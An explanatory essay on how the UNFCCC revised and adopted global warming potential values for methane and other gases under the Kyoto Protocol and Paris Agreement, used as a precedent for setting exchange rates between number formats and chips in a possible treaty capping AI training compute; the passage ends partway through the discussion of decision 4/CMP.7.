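# Revisions of global warming potential values under the UNFCCC as a precedent for compute exchange rates

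## What an exchange rate does in a treaty limit

Climate treaties limit a total that covers several greenhouse gases. Governments calculate this total by multiplying the mass of each gas by its global warming potential (GWP) and adding the results, which are expressed in CO2-equivalent. A gas's GWP is the warming influence of one kilogram of it, summed over a chosen period (usually 100 years), divided by that of one kilogram of carbon dioxide. The GWP therefore works as an exchange rate between the gas and carbon dioxide. Scientists have revised these values several times since the mid-1990s, and governments have had to decide how to handle the new values when they already had commitments based on the old ones.

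A limit on the computation used for artificial intelligence would run into a similar difficulty. AI developers use many kinds of chip and numbers of differing precision, so anyone who wants a single limit has to decide how much each kind of computation counts. Those exchange rates might also need revision as chips and training methods change. The climate record is a precedent only in the loose sense of an instructive case, and it has no legal force in negotiations over chips.

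The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), which states adopted in 1992, is the parent treaty of the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Its parties meet regularly as the Conference of the Parties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries binding emission targets for fixed periods. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each party sets its own target, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for governments and publishes global warming potential (GWP) values in its assessment reports, but those values enter treaty accounting only when the parties adopt them.

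### One total for two gases

A tonne of methane and a tonne of carbon dioxide warm the planet by very different amounts. A treaty could avoid comparing them by setting a separate limit for each gas. A single limit on both lets each party cut whichever gas is cheaper for it to cut, but requires a rate at which a cut in one gas makes up for emissions of the other. The UNFCCC's background page *Common metrics* uses the words "exchange rates" for GWPs and similar metrics.

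Some scientists object to trading one greenhouse gas for another at all. The US National Research Council, quoted in a reader's comment under Gillenwater's primer *What is a Global Warming Potential?* (2010), concluded that cuts in carbon dioxide and methane should not substitute for each other. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that it controls the long-run climate, whereas methane cuts mainly lower peak warming. This is an argument for separate limits, but the Kyoto and Paris accounting rules use a combined total, so they need an exchange rate.

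Suppose a country emits 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 million tonnes of methane a year. Gillenwater lists methane's 100-year GWP in five successive IPCC reports: the Second Assessment Report (SAR), Third (TAR), Fourth (AR4), Fifth (AR5) and Sixth (AR6). The table applies each value to these emissions.

| IPCC report | Methane GWP (100 years) | Methane, Mt CO2-equivalent | Total with carbon dioxide, Mt CO2-equivalent |
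|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (1996) | 21 | 210 | 910 |
| TAR (2001) | 23 | 230 | 930 |
| AR4 (2007) | 25 | 250 | 950 |
| AR5 (2013) | 28 | 280 | 980 |
| AR6 (2021) | 27.9 | 279 | 979 |

(AR5 and AR6 also give a slightly higher value for fossil methane that leaks unburnt, which the example ignores.)

If the country has a limit of 920 million tonnes, it complies under the SAR value and exceeds the limit under every later value, even though its emissions of each gas are the same.

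A new methane value can also change whether a country meets a percentage target, even when the accountants apply it to both the starting year and the final year. Suppose the country promises a 10 percent cut and brings carbon dioxide down from 700 to 608 million tonnes, with methane unchanged. At a methane value of 21, its total falls from 910 to 818, a cut of 10.1 percent, which meets the target. At 25, it falls from 950 to 858, a cut of 9.7 percent, which misses it. Gillenwater warns of this outcome and likens it to moving the goal after the kick. A neighbour with the same starting emissions might instead have cut methane from 10 to 6 million tonnes and left carbon dioxide alone. Its reduction is 9.2 percent at the old value and 10.5 percent at the new one, so the revision lets it meet the same target. A change of rate therefore shifts advantage between parties according to which gas they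 emit and which they have cut.

### The unit, the rate and the limit

Negotiators who want one limit over unlike things have three decisions to make, and much confusion comes from running them together.

Negotiators must choose a common unit, which determines what the total measures. The climate treaties use a tonne of CO2-equivalent, which compares gases by their warming influence summed over 100 years. Negotiators must also set a rate for converting each item into that unit, such as 21 or 25 for methane. Finally, they must set the limit, which is the number of units a party may emit.

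Different people have authority over the rate, the unit and the limit. Once governments have chosen the unit, the rate is largely a question for atmospheric scientists. The limit is a political bargain about effort and cost. The choice of unit is partly scientific and partly political, because scientists can describe what each candidate measures but cannot settle which of those things should matter in a treaty. UNFCCC material describes metrics as tools for carrying out a policy, separate in principle from its goals, but also recognizes that different climate goals may call for different metrics. In 2011 the treaty's scientific advisory body acknowledged that GWPs had not been designed with a particular policy goal in mind.

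The decisions also interact. With a limit of 920 million tonnes and methane steady at 10 million, the invented country may emit 710 million tonnes of carbon dioxide when each tonne of methane counts as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but only 670 million when it counts as 25. The new rate cuts the carbon dioxide the country may emit by 40 million tonnes, even though the limit in the treaty is the same. To keep the original bargain, parties have to adjust the limit when the rate changes or keep the old rate until the commitment ends.

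### Operations, speeds and number formats

Limits on AI are usually set in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form of scientific notation. Developers create an AI model through a training run, in which chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal values. The FLOP of the run is the total number of arithmetic steps that the chips perform. FLOP/s, which is regularly confused with FLOP, measures speed, as the number of arithmetic steps that a chip or a data centre performs per second.

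A number format is the way a chip stores each number. FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different patterns, eight allow 256 and four allow 16, so shorter formats represent numbers much more coarsely. Chips with suitable circuits can usually perform more operations per second in a shorter format, because each operation moves fewer bits and needs simpler hardware. Developers can mix formats within one training run. An FP8 operation and an FP16 operation each count as one FLOP in an unweighted total, though they may contribute unequally to the finished model.

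No treaty capping AI compute appears to be in force as of early December 2026, and the talks governments have announced are about other matters. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the dialogue the United States and China announced in September 2026 aims to share testing practices, keep human judgment in control and have each country alert the other to serious incidents. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards that the British prime minister wants the G20 to agree to in November 2027, and none of them is a compute limit.

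Draft agreements are more specific. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China, though they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (computing capacity measured in NVIDIA H100 chips) outside monitored facilities.

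A cap on a training run limits the computation performed, so inspectors need to know what the chips were doing, for how long and in which formats. A cap on hardware limits capacity, whether or not the owner uses it, and enforcing it requires an inventory of chips. National emission targets are closer to the training cap because they also limit a total that accumulates over time. However, they cover a country's whole output over a year or longer, while the draft's threshold applies to each run separately. A hardware cap is more like a limit on the number of power stations a country may own.

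The two caps can support each other. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (a round figure for illustration), 16 chips take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations, which is enough to require approval, and about five years to perform 10²⁴, which is prohibited. An owner who respects the hardware cap could therefore break the prohibition in secret only by running the chips for years. Both times halve if the same chips run twice as fast in a shorter number format and every operation still counts as one.

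The caps also need different rates. For a training cap, negotiators need a rate between operations in different formats. Suppose a developer performs 6 × 10²³ operations in FP16 and another 6 × 10²³ in FP8. If every operation counts as one, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁴ and the draft prohibits the run. If an FP8 operation counts as half an FP16 operation, the total is 9 × 10²³ and the developer may go ahead with approval. Counting all operations equally is itself an exchange rate of one to one, and negotiators need to justify it like any other.

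For a hardware cap, negotiators need an exchange rate between chips, and each chip runs at a different speed in each number format it supports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce such agreements, notes that a compute threshold can be set in total FLOP, FLOP/s or another measure such as Total Processing Performance (TPP). TPP is a US export-control rating that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of its numbers. Whichever measure they use, negotiators also have to define "equivalent" computation. It might mean computation that takes the same time on a given chip, or computation that does as much to train a model, and the two definitions could lead to different rates.

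### New values or a new metric

A value revision gives an exchange rate new numbers under the same metric, as when methane's 100-year GWP went from 21 to 25. A metric replacement changes what the total measures. For example, governments could replace the GWP, which sums a gas's warming influence over all the years up to the horizon, with global temperature potential, which compares gases by the temperature change they cause in a chosen future year. Under the UNFCCC, governments have revised GWP values more than once but have kept the 100-year GWP as the basis of their main totals. Since 2022, a decision has allowed them to report other metrics, such as global temperature potential, as supplementary information.

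A change of time horizon is harder to classify because the metric keeps its name. In AR6, methane has a GWP of 27.9 over 100 years and 81.2 over 20 years. The horizon expresses how much weight governments give to near-term warming, so a move from 100 years to 20 belongs with metric replacement. It is also a far larger change than any in the table above. Successive value revisions raised the invented country's total from 910 to 979 million tonnes, while a switch to the 20-year horizon would raise it to 1,512 million.

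The same distinction applies to compute. Suppose a treaty counts an FP8 operation as half an FP16 operation because it is thought to contribute half as much to training, and later experiments show that the figure is closer to 0.7. Adopting 0.7 would be a value revision. The run described earlier would rise from 9 × 10²³ to 1.02 × 10²⁴ FP16-equivalent operations and cross the draft's prohibition line, even though the chips had performed the same operations.

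A treaty that counted operations would in effect replace its metric if it adopted a recent industry proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (Rosario, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested in November 2026 that developers agree on common limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It is a property of the model itself, so a limit set in perplexity would need no exchange rate between FP8 and FP16. Negotiators would face other questions, starting with which text to test the models on.

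Changing the size of the limit is also separate from changing the exchange rates. Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable over time, and they allow for changes to their thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Lowering the threshold for that reason would change the limit but not the rates, because an FP8 operation could still be worth the same fraction of an FP16 operation even if both contributed more to capability.

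## How a global warming potential is calculated and why the values changed

Scientists express the warming influence in a GWP as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. The forcing from a kilogram of gas shrinks as the gas leaves the air, and gases leave at different speeds, so the calculation has to account for the forcing over the whole period.

The IPCC's *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing Supplementary Material*, which accompanies a chapter of AR5, sets this out as a ratio of two integrals:

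GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ A_gas R_gas(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ A_CO₂ R_CO₂(t) dt

H is the time horizon in years. A is the radiative efficiency, the forcing that one extra kilogram of a gas causes while it is in the air. R(t) is the fraction of that kilogram still in the air t years after its release. Climate scientists call each integral an absolute global warming potential (AGWP), so a gas's GWP is its AGWP divided by that of carbon dioxide.

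For most gases, R(t) falls exponentially. If the gas has a lifetime of τ years, R(t) = e^(−t/τ), and the integral is A × τ × (1 − e^(−H/τ)). Carbon dioxide needs a longer formula because oceans, plants and soils absorb it at very different speeds.

### Methane, step by step

AR5 gives methane a 100-year GWP of 28. A reader can reproduce this value with a pocket calculator, using inputs from the supplement and appendix to the same AR5 chapter. The appendix is the IPCC's *Lifetimes, Radiative Efficiencies and Metric Values* (2014).

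The appendix gives methane's radiative efficiency as 3.63 × 10⁻⁴ watts per square metre for each extra part per billion. One kilogram of methane raises the concentration by 3.52 × 10⁻¹⁰ parts per billion, which is the average molecular weight of air (28.97) divided by methane's (16.04), multiplied by 10⁹ and divided by the mass of the atmosphere (5.1352 × 10¹⁸ kilograms). Its forcing is therefore about 0.1277 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) per square metre. A kilogram of carbon dioxide has a forcing of 0.00175 picowatts per square metre, so methane is about 73 times as strong while both are in the air.

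Methane also warms the planet indirectly, because its chemical reactions produce ozone, a greenhouse gas, and add water vapour to the stratosphere. The IPCC put the ozone effect at 50 percent of methane's direct forcing and the water vapour effect at 15 percent. Multiplying the direct forcing by 1.65 to include both effects gives 0.2107 picowatts.

A kilogram of methane added to the atmosphere has a lifetime of 12.4 years. This is longer than an average methane molecule survives, because extra methane slows the removal of the methane already there. A fifth of the kilogram remains after 20 years and almost none after 100. Over the century, it has the same total effect as a whole kilogram that stays for 12.4 years. Multiplying the kilogram's initial forcing, 0.2107 picowatts per square metre, by 12.4 years gives methane's 100-year absolute global warming potential (AGWP), 2.61 picowatt-years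 per square metre.

For carbon dioxide the supplement uses four terms:

R_CO₂(t) = 0.2173 + 0.2240 e^(−t/394.4) + 0.2824 e^(−t/36.54) + 0.2763 e^(−t/4.304)

The first term never decays, so in the formula about 22 percent of the kilogram stays in the air indefinitely. About 41 percent is still there at year 100. Over the century, this is equivalent to the whole kilogram staying for 52.4 years, and multiplying 0.00175 by 52.4 gives an AGWP of 0.0917.

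Dividing 2.61 by 0.0917 gives just under 28.5, which the IPCC rounds to 28. Multiplying the ratios gives the same result. Methane is 73 times as strong as carbon dioxide, indirect effects multiply that by 1.65, and methane stays in the atmosphere for 12.4 years, compared with 52.4 for carbon dioxide.

### The values from SAR to AR6

The table gives 100-year values for methane and three other gases. Nitrous oxide comes largely from fertilised soils, HFC-23 is a by-product of making a refrigerant, and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) insulates electrical equipment.

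| Gas | SAR | TAR | AR4 | AR5 | AR6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 21 | 23 | 25 | 28 | 27.9 |
| Nitrous oxide | 310 | 296 | 298 | 265 | 273 |
| HFC-23 | 11,700 | 12,000 | 14,800 | 12,400 | 14,600 |
| SF₆ | 23,900 | 22,200 | 22,800 | 23,500 | 25,200 |

The SAR and AR4 columns match the AR4 section *Direct Global Warming Potentials* from the IPCC, which lists both sets. The AR5 column matches the appendix used above, and the AR6 column matches the IPCC's *Tables of greenhouse gas lifetimes, radiative efficiencies and metrics* (2021). The TAR values come from Gillenwater.

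Several of these values reversed direction. HFC-23 rose by 23 percent between TAR and AR4, fell by 16 percent in AR5 and rose by 18 percent in AR6. Nitrous oxide has changed direction at every revision. SF₆ fell once and then rose three times, ending above its starting point. Only methane rose steadily, and it stopped rising after AR5. In 2007, a negotiator could not have reliably predicted the next revision from past ones.

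### Why the values moved

Carbon dioxide's AGWP is the denominator of every GWP. When the IPCC revises it, the values for all other gases change by the same factor, even without new findings about them. For example, a table in *Rethinking methane from animal agriculture* attributes methane's rise from 21 to 23 in TAR to a 12 percent cut in the estimated forcing of a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In AR4, the IPCC used a radiative efficiency for carbon dioxide that was 8.7 percent lower than in TAR.

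GWP values changed partly because the atmosphere is changing. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation only at certain wavelengths, and as its concentration rises, less radiation is left at those wavelengths for an extra kilogram to absorb. The oceans also take up a smaller share of each new kilogram, so more of it stays in the air. These opposing effects do not cancel exactly. Carbon dioxide's 100-year AGWP was 0.0869 in AR4, 0.0917 in AR5 and 0.0895 in AR6.

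Nitrous oxide's GWP rose from 265 in AR5 to 273 in AR6, mostly because carbon dioxide's AGWP, the denominator, fell by 2.4 percent. Nitrous oxide's own AGWP barely changed, going from 24.3 to 24.5.

Another cause is the treatment of climate–carbon feedbacks. Land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide as the planet warms, so a kilogram of methane or any other greenhouse gas leaves some extra carbon dioxide in the air through the warming it causes. The IPCC's AR5 chapter, *Anthropogenic and Natural Radiative Forcing*, notes that successive reports handled this inconsistently. SAR and TAR left the feedback out of carbon dioxide's decay curve. AR4 included it for carbon dioxide but not for the other gases, which may have understated their relative effect.

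AR5 published two sets of values. With the feedback counted for carbon dioxide only, methane's GWP is 28 and nitrous oxide's is 265. With the feedback counted for every gas, they are 34 and 298. The IPCC thought the second set, which treats all gases consistently, was likely to be the better estimate, but it warned that the uncertainty about the feedback was about as large as the feedback itself. Leaving the feedback out for every gas would also be consistent. It would lower carbon dioxide's AGWP by 13 to 15 percent, which would raise methane's GWP from 28.5 to about 33, close to the 34 in the second set.

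The remaining causes are revised estimates of each gas's strength, lifetime and indirect effects. The next table shows how methane's value changed over two revisions. The rows up to AR5 come from putting the AR5 inputs into the AR4 calculation one at a time. The later rows come from *Emission metrics in WG I* (Collins and Frame, 2021), a slide presentation on the AR6 values.

| Change | Methane GWP after the change |
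|---|---|
| AR4 value before rounding | 25.2 |
| Indirect effects add 65 percent, not 40 | 29.6 |
| Lifetime is 12.4 years, not 12 | 30.6 |
| Slightly lower radiative efficiency | 30.0 |
| Higher AGWP for carbon dioxide (gives AR5) | 28.5 |
| Gas concentrations updated to 2019 | 29.5 |
| New calculations of radiative forcing | 35.2 |
| Rapid adjustments of the atmosphere | 30.4 |
| New chemistry | 27.7 |
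| New lifetime (11.8 years) | 26.4 |
| Feedback counted for methane too (gives AR6) | 27.9 |

(Rapid adjustments are changes in air temperature and clouds that follow quickly after a gas enters the air, before the surface has warmed.)

The largest change to methane's value between AR4 and AR5 came from the ozone effect, which the IPCC doubled from 25 to 50 percent of the direct forcing after new studies. The published value barely changed between AR5 and AR6, but only because later steps in the revision offset one that had raised it by 19 percent. A stable value can therefore result from large corrections that happen to cancel out. The size of the change also depends on which AR5 value is used. AR6 includes the climate-carbon feedback for all gases, so the closest AR5 counterpart is 34, and methane's value fell by 18 percent from there.

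HFC-23's GWP fell in AR5 and rose again in AR6 through a combination of causes. In AR5 the IPCC lowered its estimate of the gas's lifetime from 270 to 222 years and slightly reduced its estimate of radiative efficiency, which lowered the gas's AGWP by about 11 percent. Carbon dioxide's AGWP rose by nearly 6 percent, so HFC-23's GWP fell by more than its AGWP did. In AR6 a higher radiative efficiency and the feedback raised HFC-23's AGWP by 15 percent, while carbon dioxide's AGWP fell.

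AR5 began to account for nitrous oxide's chemical effect on methane. Every 100 extra molecules of nitrous oxide in the air lead to about 36 fewer molecules of methane, and the IPCC subtracted the warming that this avoids. This helped lower nitrous oxide's GWP from 298 to 265, even though its estimated lifetime had lengthened.

Even a perfectly accurate GWP would eventually need revision, because the IPCC calculates each set of values for an atmosphere held at present-day concentrations, and those concentrations keep changing. Studies reviewed in the AR5 chapter suggest that methane's 100-year GWP would rise by 10 to 20 percent by 2100 if emissions follow a low or middle path, but fall by up to 10 percent by mid-century if they follow the highest path.

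### Why fossil methane has its own value

Methane in the air eventually oxidises to carbon dioxide. If the methane leaked from a gas well, this carbon dioxide causes some additional warming because its carbon is new to the atmosphere, whereas methane from a cow or a rice field returns carbon that was recently there.

AR5 gives 30 for fossil methane instead of 28. This increase is cautious because the calculation assumes that half of the carbon reaches the ground as formaldehyde and never becomes carbon dioxide. AR6 gives 29.8 for fossil methane and 27.0 for other methane. The difference of 2.8 is close to the 2.75 kilograms of carbon dioxide that a kilogram of methane produces when all its carbon oxidises. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *Which methane GWP value do I use?* criticises AR6 for scattering its methane values over three sections and two volumes. Including the 27.9 in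 the table of values above, AR6 gives three different 100-year values for methane.

The choice between the two methane values, 29.8 and 27.0, depends partly on how the leaked carbon is counted. Collins and Frame give the example of a fuel containing 1,000 tonnes of carbon, of which 20 tonnes escape as 26.7 tonnes of methane. One accountant records carbon dioxide only for the 980 tonnes that burn and multiplies the methane by 29.8. Another records carbon dioxide for all 1,000 tonnes and multiplies the methane by 27.0. Both arrive at about 4,388 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. An accountant who records all 1,000 tonnes and also uses 29.8 counts the leaked carbon twice. The values that parties later adopted for the Paris Agreement exclude the separate value for fossil methane.

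### Revisions and uncertainty

Every value in these tables is a best estimate within a wide range. In AR4 the IPCC put the uncertainty of direct GWPs at ±35 percent, meaning a 90 percent chance that the true value lies within that range. The AR5 uncertainty for methane over 100 years was ±40 percent. For AR6, Collins and Frame give ±11 on a value of 27.9, or about 40 percent.

The revisions look small compared with the uncertainty in the values. Methane's AR6 range of about 17 to 39 includes every value since SAR, as well as the 34 that AR5 gives with full feedbacks. The same holds for nitrous oxide and HFC-23 if one applies the ±30 percent that AR5 gives for long-lived gases. Collins and Frame say that all the successive updates fell within the uncertainty range. More research has not narrowed the range for methane. The IPCC's estimate of the uncertainty in carbon dioxide's AGWP rose from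 ±15 percent in AR4 to ±26 percent in AR5, after a comparison of many carbon-cycle models.

Because that error is in the denominator, it affects the GWP of every other gas. If carbon dioxide's AGWP is a fifth too high, the GWPs of methane, nitrous oxide and HFC-23 are all too low by the same factor, but the exchange rates between those three gases are unaffected. The uncertainty about carbon dioxide therefore matters most for a party that wants to trade cuts in carbon dioxide against cuts in another gas.

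An old value can lie inside the uncertainty range and still be a poor estimate. Methane's SAR value of 21 is a quarter below the AR6 figure, and an emissions total uses one number with no range, so the whole difference ends up in the accounts. It can reasonably be argued that a treaty loses little by keeping an old value the science has not ruled out, but only when the change is small and many commitments depend on the old number.

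### What scientists estimate and what somebody has to choose

Radiative efficiencies, lifetimes and the decay of carbon dioxide are questions of fact, which scientists answer with laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and models, and can correct as new evidence appears. Evidence cannot settle the choice of time horizon, however. The IPCC states in AR5 that there is no scientific argument for preferring 100 years to other periods and calls the choice a value judgement. Its first assessment, in 1990, presented 20, 100 and 500 years only as "candidates for discussion". Governments later adopted the 100-year version for the Kyoto Protocol.

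The AR6 values for the three horizons show how much rests on that choice.

| Gas | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 81.2 | 27.9 | 7.95 |
| Nitrous oxide | 273 | 273 | 130 |
| HFC-23 | 12,400 | 14,600 | 10,500 |
| SF₆ | 18,300 | 25,200 | 34,100 |

Methane does most of its warming early. Its AGWP reaches 1.98 by year 20, about 80 percent of its 100-year total of 2.49, and barely increases between years 100 and 500. Methane's GWP falls as the horizon lengthens mainly because the denominator, carbon dioxide's AGWP, keeps growing, from 0.0243 at 20 years to 0.0895 at 100 and 0.314 at 500. The GWP of SF₆, which has a lifetime of 3,200 years, rises with the horizon. One kilogram of SF₆ is equivalent to 225 kilograms of methane over 20 years and about 900 kilograms over 100.

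Switching to the 20-year horizon would change methane's value far more than the revisions have, but revisions would continue. Methane's 20-year value rose by half, from 56 in SAR to 84 in AR5, then fell slightly to 81.2.

The horizon is the most visible of several choices in the calculation. The IPCC's *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007), part of AR4, lists several simplifications in the standard GWP. The calculation weights every year before the horizon equally and ignores later years, whereas economists usually give future effects a gradually declining weight. It assumes a single pulse of gas released into an otherwise unchanging atmosphere. It also adds up forcing instead of temperature, sea level or damage.

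Because GWP adds up forcing over the whole time horizon, it still counts a gas's early forcing long after the resulting warming has faded. HFC-134a, a refrigerant with a lifetime of about 13 years, has a 500-year GWP of 371 according to the AR5 supplement, although its effect on temperature is close to zero for several centuries before year 500. For the same reason, a package of emission cuts with a large share of methane cools the planet less by the end of the century than a package of carbon dioxide cuts alone with the same CO2-equivalent total. The AR5 chapter notes that "relative cumulative forcing index" would be a more accurate name than global warming potential.

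The size of climate–carbon feedbacks is a scientific question, but whether a GWP should include them is partly a matter of definition. AR5 attributes some of the differences between reports to "inconsistent and ambiguous definitions". Including the feedbacks for methane, as the IPCC already did for carbon dioxide, raises methane's GWP from 28 to 34 without any new measurement of the gas. That increase is larger than any revision of the published value from one report to the next.

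In AR4 the IPCC still recommended GWPs for comparing long-lived gases. It judged that a policy covering several gases was very likely to have advantages over one limited to carbon dioxide, even with a flawed exchange rate. It also noted that there was no scientific, economic or political agreement on the right time horizon for judging dangerous climate change, so knowing the GWP's faults was not enough to choose a replacement.

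## How new values became binding under Kyoto and Paris

Each set of GWP values has three dates: when the IPCC published it, when the parties to a treaty adopted it, and when countries first had to use it. The last two differ because the parties usually allow time before new values become compulsory.

The parties adopt values in numbered decisions, and the letters in each number show which body made the decision. CP is the Conference of the Parties to the UNFCCC (called "the Convention" in the decisions), CMP is the meeting of the parties to the Kyoto Protocol, and CMA is the meeting of the parties to the Paris Agreement. All three meet at the same annual conference, but each decides only for its own treaty, so adopting one set of values may take several decisions.

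| Values (year published) | Purpose | Adopted | First compulsory use | Years from publication to adoption | Years from publication to compulsory use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAR (1996) | Kyoto targets, 2008–2012 | December 1997 (2/CP.3) | January 2008 | 1 | 12 |
| TAR (2001) | None | Never | Never | – | – |
| AR4 (2007) | Kyoto targets, 2013–2020 | December 2011 (4/CMP.7) | January 2013 | 4 | 6 |
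| AR4 (2007) | Developed countries' annual inventories | November 2013 (24/CP.19) | April 2015 | 6 | 8 |
| AR5 (2013) | Reports under the Paris Agreement | December 2018 (18/CMA.1) | December 2024 | 5 | 11 |
| AR5 (2013) | All parties' reports under the Convention | November 2022 (7/CP.27) | December 2024 | 9 | 11 |
| AR6 (2021) | None so far | None found | None found | – | – |

Each adopted set of values became compulsory six to twelve years after the IPCC published it. By the end of the year it became compulsory, the IPCC had always published a newer set. When the first Kyoto commitment period opened in 2008, the SAR values were already two reports out of date.

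### Kyoto's rule against changing values during a commitment

GWPs were optional at first. A committee decision reproduced in a United Nations document let countries use them in their national reports until the first Conference of the Parties decided the matter. According to the UNFCCC overview of its metric decisions, that conference kept them optional in 1995 (4/CP.1) and referred countries to the 100-year values in a 1994 IPCC special report. A year later the parties replaced those values with the SAR values (9/CP.2), which were also optional.

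The Kyoto targets needed a firmer rule on GWP values, because a country could not calculate its limit without them. Article 3.7 of the Protocol sets each country's assigned amount, the total it could emit over the 2008–2012 commitment period, as a percentage of its base-year emissions in CO2-equivalent, multiplied by five. A country with a 92 percent target and base-year emissions of 910 million tonnes would receive 0.92 × 910 × 5, or 4,186 million tonnes. Methane's GWP affects both the base-year figure and the emissions that count against the assigned amount. If governments had raised it in 2010 for current emissions only, every country would have used up its assigned amount faster.

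The rule that prevents this is Article 5.3 of the *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), cited here from the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy. Countries must use the GWPs that the IPCC has accepted and that the Conference of the Parties agreed at its third session, in Kyoto. The Protocol's parties must regularly review the values and revise them where appropriate, but a revision applies only to commitments for "any commitment period adopted subsequent to that revision". Article 5.2 has a parallel rule for the methods countries use to estimate their emissions.

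The article required governments to review GWP values, and let them update a value as often as the science required without affecting targets they had already agreed. The drawback was that countries would keep using values everybody knew to be out of date, possibly for many years.

The negotiators reached this rule late. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), a technical paper for the UNFCCC, reconstructs the talks article by article. The European Union and the United States wanted the Protocol to use the IPCC's GWPs. The G-77 and China, the main group of developing countries, generally opposed GWPs because of their scientific uncertainty. The United States later proposed leaving the choice of values to the first meeting of the Protocol's parties, which would take place only after the treaty entered into force.

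In mid-1997 some delegations objected to a similar American proposal to have the parties choose estimation methods at their first meeting, because governments would then adopt the Protocol without knowing how much they had promised to cut. The same objection applies to GWPs. The negotiators' alternative was to settle the methods at the Kyoto conference, and the chairman's October draft took the same approach to GWPs.

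The chairman, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, also asked the treaty's Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA) to prepare a decision confirming the SAR values. Delegates there thought it was too early to agree, partly because the G-77 and China still opposed GWPs. The article went to Kyoto with its paragraph on GWPs in square brackets, which mark text the parties have not agreed on.

By the time delegates took up the article in Kyoto on 3 December 1997, the G-77 and China had accepted a single target covering several gases, and with it the use of GWPs. The remaining dispute was about revisions to the values, because governments wanted to be certain how large their commitments were but also wanted to use better methods as they became available. Depledge identifies the key question as whether revised values should apply to existing targets or only to targets adopted afterwards.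 The United States and the European Union agreed wording within a day. New Zealand then asked to add the word "adopted" after "commitment period". The European Union objected, but the final text included the word.

The word "adopted" matters because parties negotiate targets years before the period they cover. Suppose they had agreed targets in 2005 for 2013–2017 and revised the GWPs in 2007. A rule that applied revisions to any period that began after them would have changed the value of those targets after governments had agreed them. Under the final wording, the 2005 targets would keep the old values, because a revision applies only to periods adopted after it. The negotiators used the same formula in Article 4.4 for the European Union's joint target, so that countries joining or leaving the Union would not alter its existing commitments.

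The conference adopted the values on 11 December 1997, the same day it adopted the Protocol. Decision 2/CP.3 (UNFCCC, 1997) reaffirms the 100-year SAR values. Countries could also report totals over another time horizon, but "for information purposes only". At China's request, the decision notes the "inherent and complicated uncertainties" in GWP estimates. This wording recorded the developing countries' objection without changing the calculation, and the parties repeated it when they adopted the AR4 values in 2011.

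### Why the parties never adopted the TAR values

The TAR values appeared in 2001, four years after the parties had adopted the first Kyoto targets. Article 5.3 therefore barred their use in the first commitment period. The parties could have used them for the second, but the IPCC had published AR4 by the time they were choosing values for that period. Governments can skip a set of values in this way whenever the IPCC publishes more often than they adopt targets.

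The Kyoto rule did not apply to ordinary reporting under the Convention, where the parties were free to switch to newer values. In 2002, a year after TAR, they took two decisions on reporting and kept the SAR values in both. According to the UNFCCC overview, decision 18/CP.8 covers developed countries, and 17/CP.8 covers developing countries that choose to report a combined total. The parties probably kept the SAR values because developed countries would otherwise have had to publish one total for the Convention and another for their Kyoto targets. TAR's changes were also small for most gases, so the parties had little to gain from publishing a second total.

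### Choosing values for the second commitment period

In April 2010 the parties had still not decided whether to use the SAR or AR4 values after 2012. The draft decision in the UNFCCC's *Documentation to facilitate negotiations among Parties* (2010) lists both in square brackets as alternatives and does not include the TAR values.

Some parties wanted to extend the Protocol to gases for which SAR has no GWP. Under the same draft, if the parties kept the SAR values and added such gases, countries would have used AR4 values for the new gases only. Each total would then have combined two sets of GWPs with different carbon dioxide denominators. Taking all the values from AR4 avoided this problem. That may have helped settle the choice, although the drafts do not give a reason for it.

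On 10 December 2011, negotiators in Durban sent the UNFCCC's *Consideration of further commitments for Annex I Parties under the Kyoto Protocol* (2011) to the meeting of the Protocol's parties. The draft no longer had brackets around the choice of values, and AR4 was the only option. The parties adopted it the next day as decision 4/CMP.7, which is in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2012). Three paragraphs of the decision govern the change of values.

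Paragraph 5 requires countries to use the 100-year AR4 values for the second commitment period. It identifies them by table and column, and specifies the corrected version of the table in the IPCC's erratum. Because the reference is this exact, there is no doubt about which values are binding, and a later IPCC report does not affect the accounts until the parties amend the reference.

Paragraph 12 repeats the rule that a change applies only to commitment periods adopted afterwards. Article 5.3 mentions only revisions to GWPs, but paragraph 12 also covers a decision "to change the metric". If governments replaced GWP with, say, global temperature potential, they would therefore have to leave existing targets in the old unit.

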